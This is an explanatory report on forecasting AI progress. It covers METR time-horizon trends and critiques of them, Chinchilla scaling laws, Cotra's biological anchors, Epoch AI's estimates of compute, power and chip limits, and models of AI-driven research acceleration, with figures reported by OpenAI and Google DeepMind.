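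Difficulty rose almost steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly changed between about two and 30 minutes. A system that could do three-minute tasks was therefore already close to doing 30-minute ones, while the next tenfold increase required much more improvement. The model also predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's method did on all 12 measures. Most of this gain in prediction was for systems with time horizons of 2–15 minutes.

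Some of the growth after GPT-4, whose time horizon was about four minutes, was probably easier than it looks on METR's chart. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured time horizons grew exponentially. Their own estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, produced a chart almost identical to METR's. This suggests METR's line tracks general ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

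Their finding is a bigger problem for forecasts of tasks that take weeks, because difficulty could flatten again or rise steeply beyond the range METR has measured. If it flattened, the time horizon would jump without any unusual progress in AI, and if it rose steeply, the time horizon would seem to stall while AI kept improving.

How long a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found only a weak relationship between human time and difficulty in video understanding and in a broad range of economically useful tasks.

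### Why growth rates are steadier than levels

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. METR treats each figure as exact, although it often comes from only a few people and excludes those who failed. Counting failed attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR timed happened to be unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

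The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, every time horizon is too short by the same factor, which shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. That error equals 1.2 doublings, so with a four-month doubling time it shifts the date of any milestone by about five months.

The slope would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used stronger professionals for harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. Testing this requires data METR has not published.

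### Judgement and ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and AI companies can train their systems on the same kind of task through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on tasks where nobody can quickly judge the work, and METR added some of these in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems tried to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

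Ordinary jobs require more judgement and background knowledge than METR's main tasks. METR compares its time horizons with what a new employee could do, not someone who already knows the project. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six systems real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

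Naam tried to measure the gap with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, time horizons converted from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as the horizon implied by OpenAI's research work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 curve, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam concluded that the charts are badly misleading about both current ability and future growth.

The ratios probably overstate the gap in ability. Some tasks researchers give an AI may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may be able to do that only on tasks a few minutes long. A comparison at 50% success would be less sensitive to impossible tasks.

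OpenAI's figures for longer tasks also show rapid growth. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. If success fell with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, that rise would equal 1.9 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every 3.8 months. This is only a rough check because the mix of tasks may have changed, but the result is close to METR's 3.6 months.

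If ordinary work and benchmark tasks improve at the same rate, a forecaster can treat the gap as a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam finds that the gap at 80% success has been widening. If so, the delay would be longer and keep growing.

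## Forecasting AI from computing power and its limits

Some forecasters use time horizons and benchmark scores, which measure what AI systems can do. Others start from what companies put into the systems, mainly computing power, much as Wright's law starts from production. Companies order chips and electricity years ahead, so forecasters can already see some of the future growth in computing power. They then have to estimate how much it will improve what the systems can do.

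### Neural scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use bigger models and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

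L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain how another person's sentence will end. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

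Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the company's Gopher model was too big for its budget. They predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it did. The last three columns show the formula applied to both models.

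| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

An earlier scaling law had led to a worse recommendation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times as much computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2 times. Kaplan's group had mostly used smaller models, with a training schedule that suited only one length of run.

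The newer formula has a similar weakness. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the tested models used more computing power than the ones it was fitted to. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

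### What the floor limits

If a developer divides computing power well between model size and training data, each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, E. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 350,000 times as many as Gopher used, would reduce the loss to about 1.73. Chinchilla was already within 0.25 of the floor in 2022, so someone who looked only at the loss might think AI was nearly finished by then.

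But E limits how well a model can guess text, and loss is an average over every token, most of which have little to do with hard problems. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a difficult question. A model that goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to being almost certain of it lowers its average loss by

ln(100)/1,000 = 0.0046

That is less than a tenth of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Developers can also train a model to give correct answers instead of likely ones, let it use tools, and give it longer to work, none of which the formula includes.

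E isn't the same for all text. The fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different collection of web pages, implies a floor of 1.87.

The weak step in these forecasts is converting loss into abilities. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on the MMLU exam, a gain that cannot be calculated from the loss formula alone. A forecaster can fit a second curve that relates loss to scores on a particular test, but the forecast then depends on two extrapolations, and the second is limited because test scores cannot exceed 100%.

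### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) used brains as a reference point to get around this problem. She wanted to know when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first estimated how much computing the training would take, using several biological comparisons, including one based on the human brain and another on all the animal nervous systems in evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she divided 90% of the probability among these comparisons and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected spending on computing, its price, and the efficiency of training algorithms. Multiplying computing by efficiency gives effective compute, and the forecast date is when effective compute reaches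 the estimated requirement. Her median was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031, according to a comparison by Epoch AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the projections with later data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the forecast 1.3 times. The forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly close.

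An error in the assumed growth rate of effective compute usually shifts the forecast date more than an error in the amount required. If effective compute has to rise a trillionfold, that takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by less than four years even at the slower rate. Critics concentrated on the strange biological comparisons used to estimate the requirement, which turned out to matter less than the growth rate.

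Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to improve results on a narrow benchmark. Even without that adjustment, the study implies only a 1.7-fold gain each year. She warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

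According to Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and Davidson's model gives 2030 with the corrected growth rates. That shows how sensitive the model is to those rates, but it doesn't confirm the new date. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expects AGI in 2050. Since nobody has built transformative AI yet, only the projections of inputs can be scored.

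Cotra has moved her own dates earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In March 2026 she put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year at about 10%, meaning that a company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by only 25%. With less than four weeks left in the year, no company has reported anything close to that.

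A newer approach bases forecasts on AI's measured performance instead of on the human brain. The AI Futures Project's model, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. The forecaster still has to guess which time horizon is long enough.

### Epoch AI's four constraints

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year, from about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 to 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, but did not try to predict AI abilities.

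| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that training would need 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or about 6 gigawatts. That is more than the 5 gigawatts that all the data centres in Northern Virginia,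 the largest American hub, could draw in 2024.

Latency, the least familiar constraint, limits how many batches of text a model can process in a training run of fixed length. The model processes batches one after another, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order while thousands of chips exchange results.

Epoch concluded that the 2030 training run was probably feasible, and that power would most likely be the first constraint, followed by chips. It left open whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the cluster.

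### Computing, power and spending by late 2026

Companies seldom publish how much computing their largest models use, so the best way to check Epoch's forecast is to look at the inputs, which have stayed close to it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs also get 20% longer each year, as Epoch had assumed, the largest possible run at one site grows 3.9-fold a year.

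The 2024 study also forecast chip supply well. It projected that the number of AI chips made would grow by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so total computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, within that range.

Electricity use at the largest AI sites has grown at least as fast as Epoch AI expected. The largest site in August 2024 was xAI's Colossus, with about 100,000 H100 chips. If the computing power of the largest site doubled every seven months, it would equal roughly 900,000 H100s by June 2026. That would require 1.5 gigawatts with H100s and less with newer chips. Epoch had thought that sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. In a later forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute, it expected the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

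Spending on computing is rising fast enough to become a problem. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's growth continued at that rate for two more years, its spending would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion.

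The supply of chips poses a similar problem. If the computing used for a training run grows fourfold a year while the total supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply will be ten times as large after five years. As with research on Moore's law, the computing used for training can't outgrow its source forever. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that growth in training will become three to four times slower after 2027–2029, so progress like that of the past six years would take 20 to 25 years.

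Longer construction times could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, but that Meta's planned site of over 1.5 gigawatts will take four or five years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still considers it feasible for exponential growth to continue until the end of the decade. The 2024 forecast has held for its first two years, when growth was easiest to sustain.

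### Which proposed limits are ceilings

Most proposed limits on AI apply to a particular way of building it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) separates the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data from those of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would lose some unfair games. The table sorts the main proposed limits into the same categories as those for engines and solar cells.

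| Proposed limit | Kind | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of text (E) | Theoretical, but only for prediction error | Nothing, for a given body of text |
| Human-written text | Design limit | Images, video, AI-generated data |
| Electricity, chips and money | Economic limit | Investment, more efficient chips |
| Latency | Design limit | Different networks, larger batches |
| Silicon chips and neural networks | Design limit | Other hardware or algorithms |
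| Best possible reasoning | Theoretical ceiling, location unknown | Nothing |

Design limits can still matter for years. A company that runs out of training text in 2028 still has a shortage, even if a different method might need less. But people have previously announced such limits too early.

In 2022 a reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* worried that only about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available, while Cotra's median model would need 22 trillion. Two years later developers were training on 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion. The worry was premature, but it had some basis. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need around 800 trillion tokens, more than the entire indexed web.

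In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. He may have been right about pre-training, but companies were already putting more effort into step-by-step reasoning, and over the next year time horizons grew faster than before. Anyone who took the plateau for a limit on AI made the same mistake as the chip engineers of the 1970s, who thought the technology could go no further because one method had reached its limit.

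A third claim, that training models to reason about mathematics and code did not make them equally good at tasks such as organising an event, has held up better. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that this made some people inside AI companies less optimistic in 2025. AI agents have improved a lot since then, but METR and Epoch still found them weak at work that requires judgement in tests in late 2026. The gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks has therefore lasted through a period of very fast growth in computing.

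### When AI does the research

All these forecasts treat research effort as something people supply. If AI does the research, better AI means more research effort, and progress could speed up without more staff.

Ord recounts a simple version from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to double computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

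Solomonoff's version ignores the fact that research gets harder. For chips, each doubling has needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. If doubling the speed of AI researchers doubles the research they do, each doubling takes 1.14/2, or 57%, as long as the last. The total is

2/(1 − 0.57) = 4.7 years

Harder research therefore delays infinity by only eight months. Economists write the general case as

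growth in A per year = k × A^r

where A measures the technology and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, A becomes infinite by a fixed date.

Ord objects that the equation assumes improvements feed back instantly. In reality, somebody has to design, build and test each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, growth can be no faster than if every cycle took that minimum. Only a finite number of cycles fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by then.

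If no generation in the chip example can take less than six months, the first three doublings take 3.8 years, and speed then doubles every six months. After ten years, computers are about 33,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times at the old pace.

The upper bound rules out infinite growth but allows enormous growth, and it depends on a minimum nobody has measured. Ord notes that a cycle might take decades for a new kind of lithography, months for pre-training and seconds for the software around a model. He doubts that the quick cycles can produce much progress on their own, because they improve only a small part of the system. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate for a while, settle into faster exponential growth, and then level off as AI approaches some ceiling.

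### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

The companies' own figures suggest that AI is contributing a good deal of research but has not taken it over. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

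The tasks that AI can't do limit the overall gain. If research consisted of equally long tasks done one after another, and agents finished 46% of them instantly, research would go at most

1/(1 − 0.46) = 1.9 times as fast

The real gain is probably smaller, since people have to check the agents' work and experiments still take time to run.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an unusually good score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

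Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect is recent, or if AI is helping the company keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Until Google publishes newer figures, the October report deserves more weight because it was based on measurements.

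OpenAI's figures don't contradict it, because they count completed tasks rather than measure the pace of progress. The strongest evidence of a speed-up is still METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index rose twice as fast in the latest year, but it can't show whether growth will keep accelerating. Ord points out that growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months fits both a curve that reaches infinity and one that never does. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much shorter the cycle is getting.
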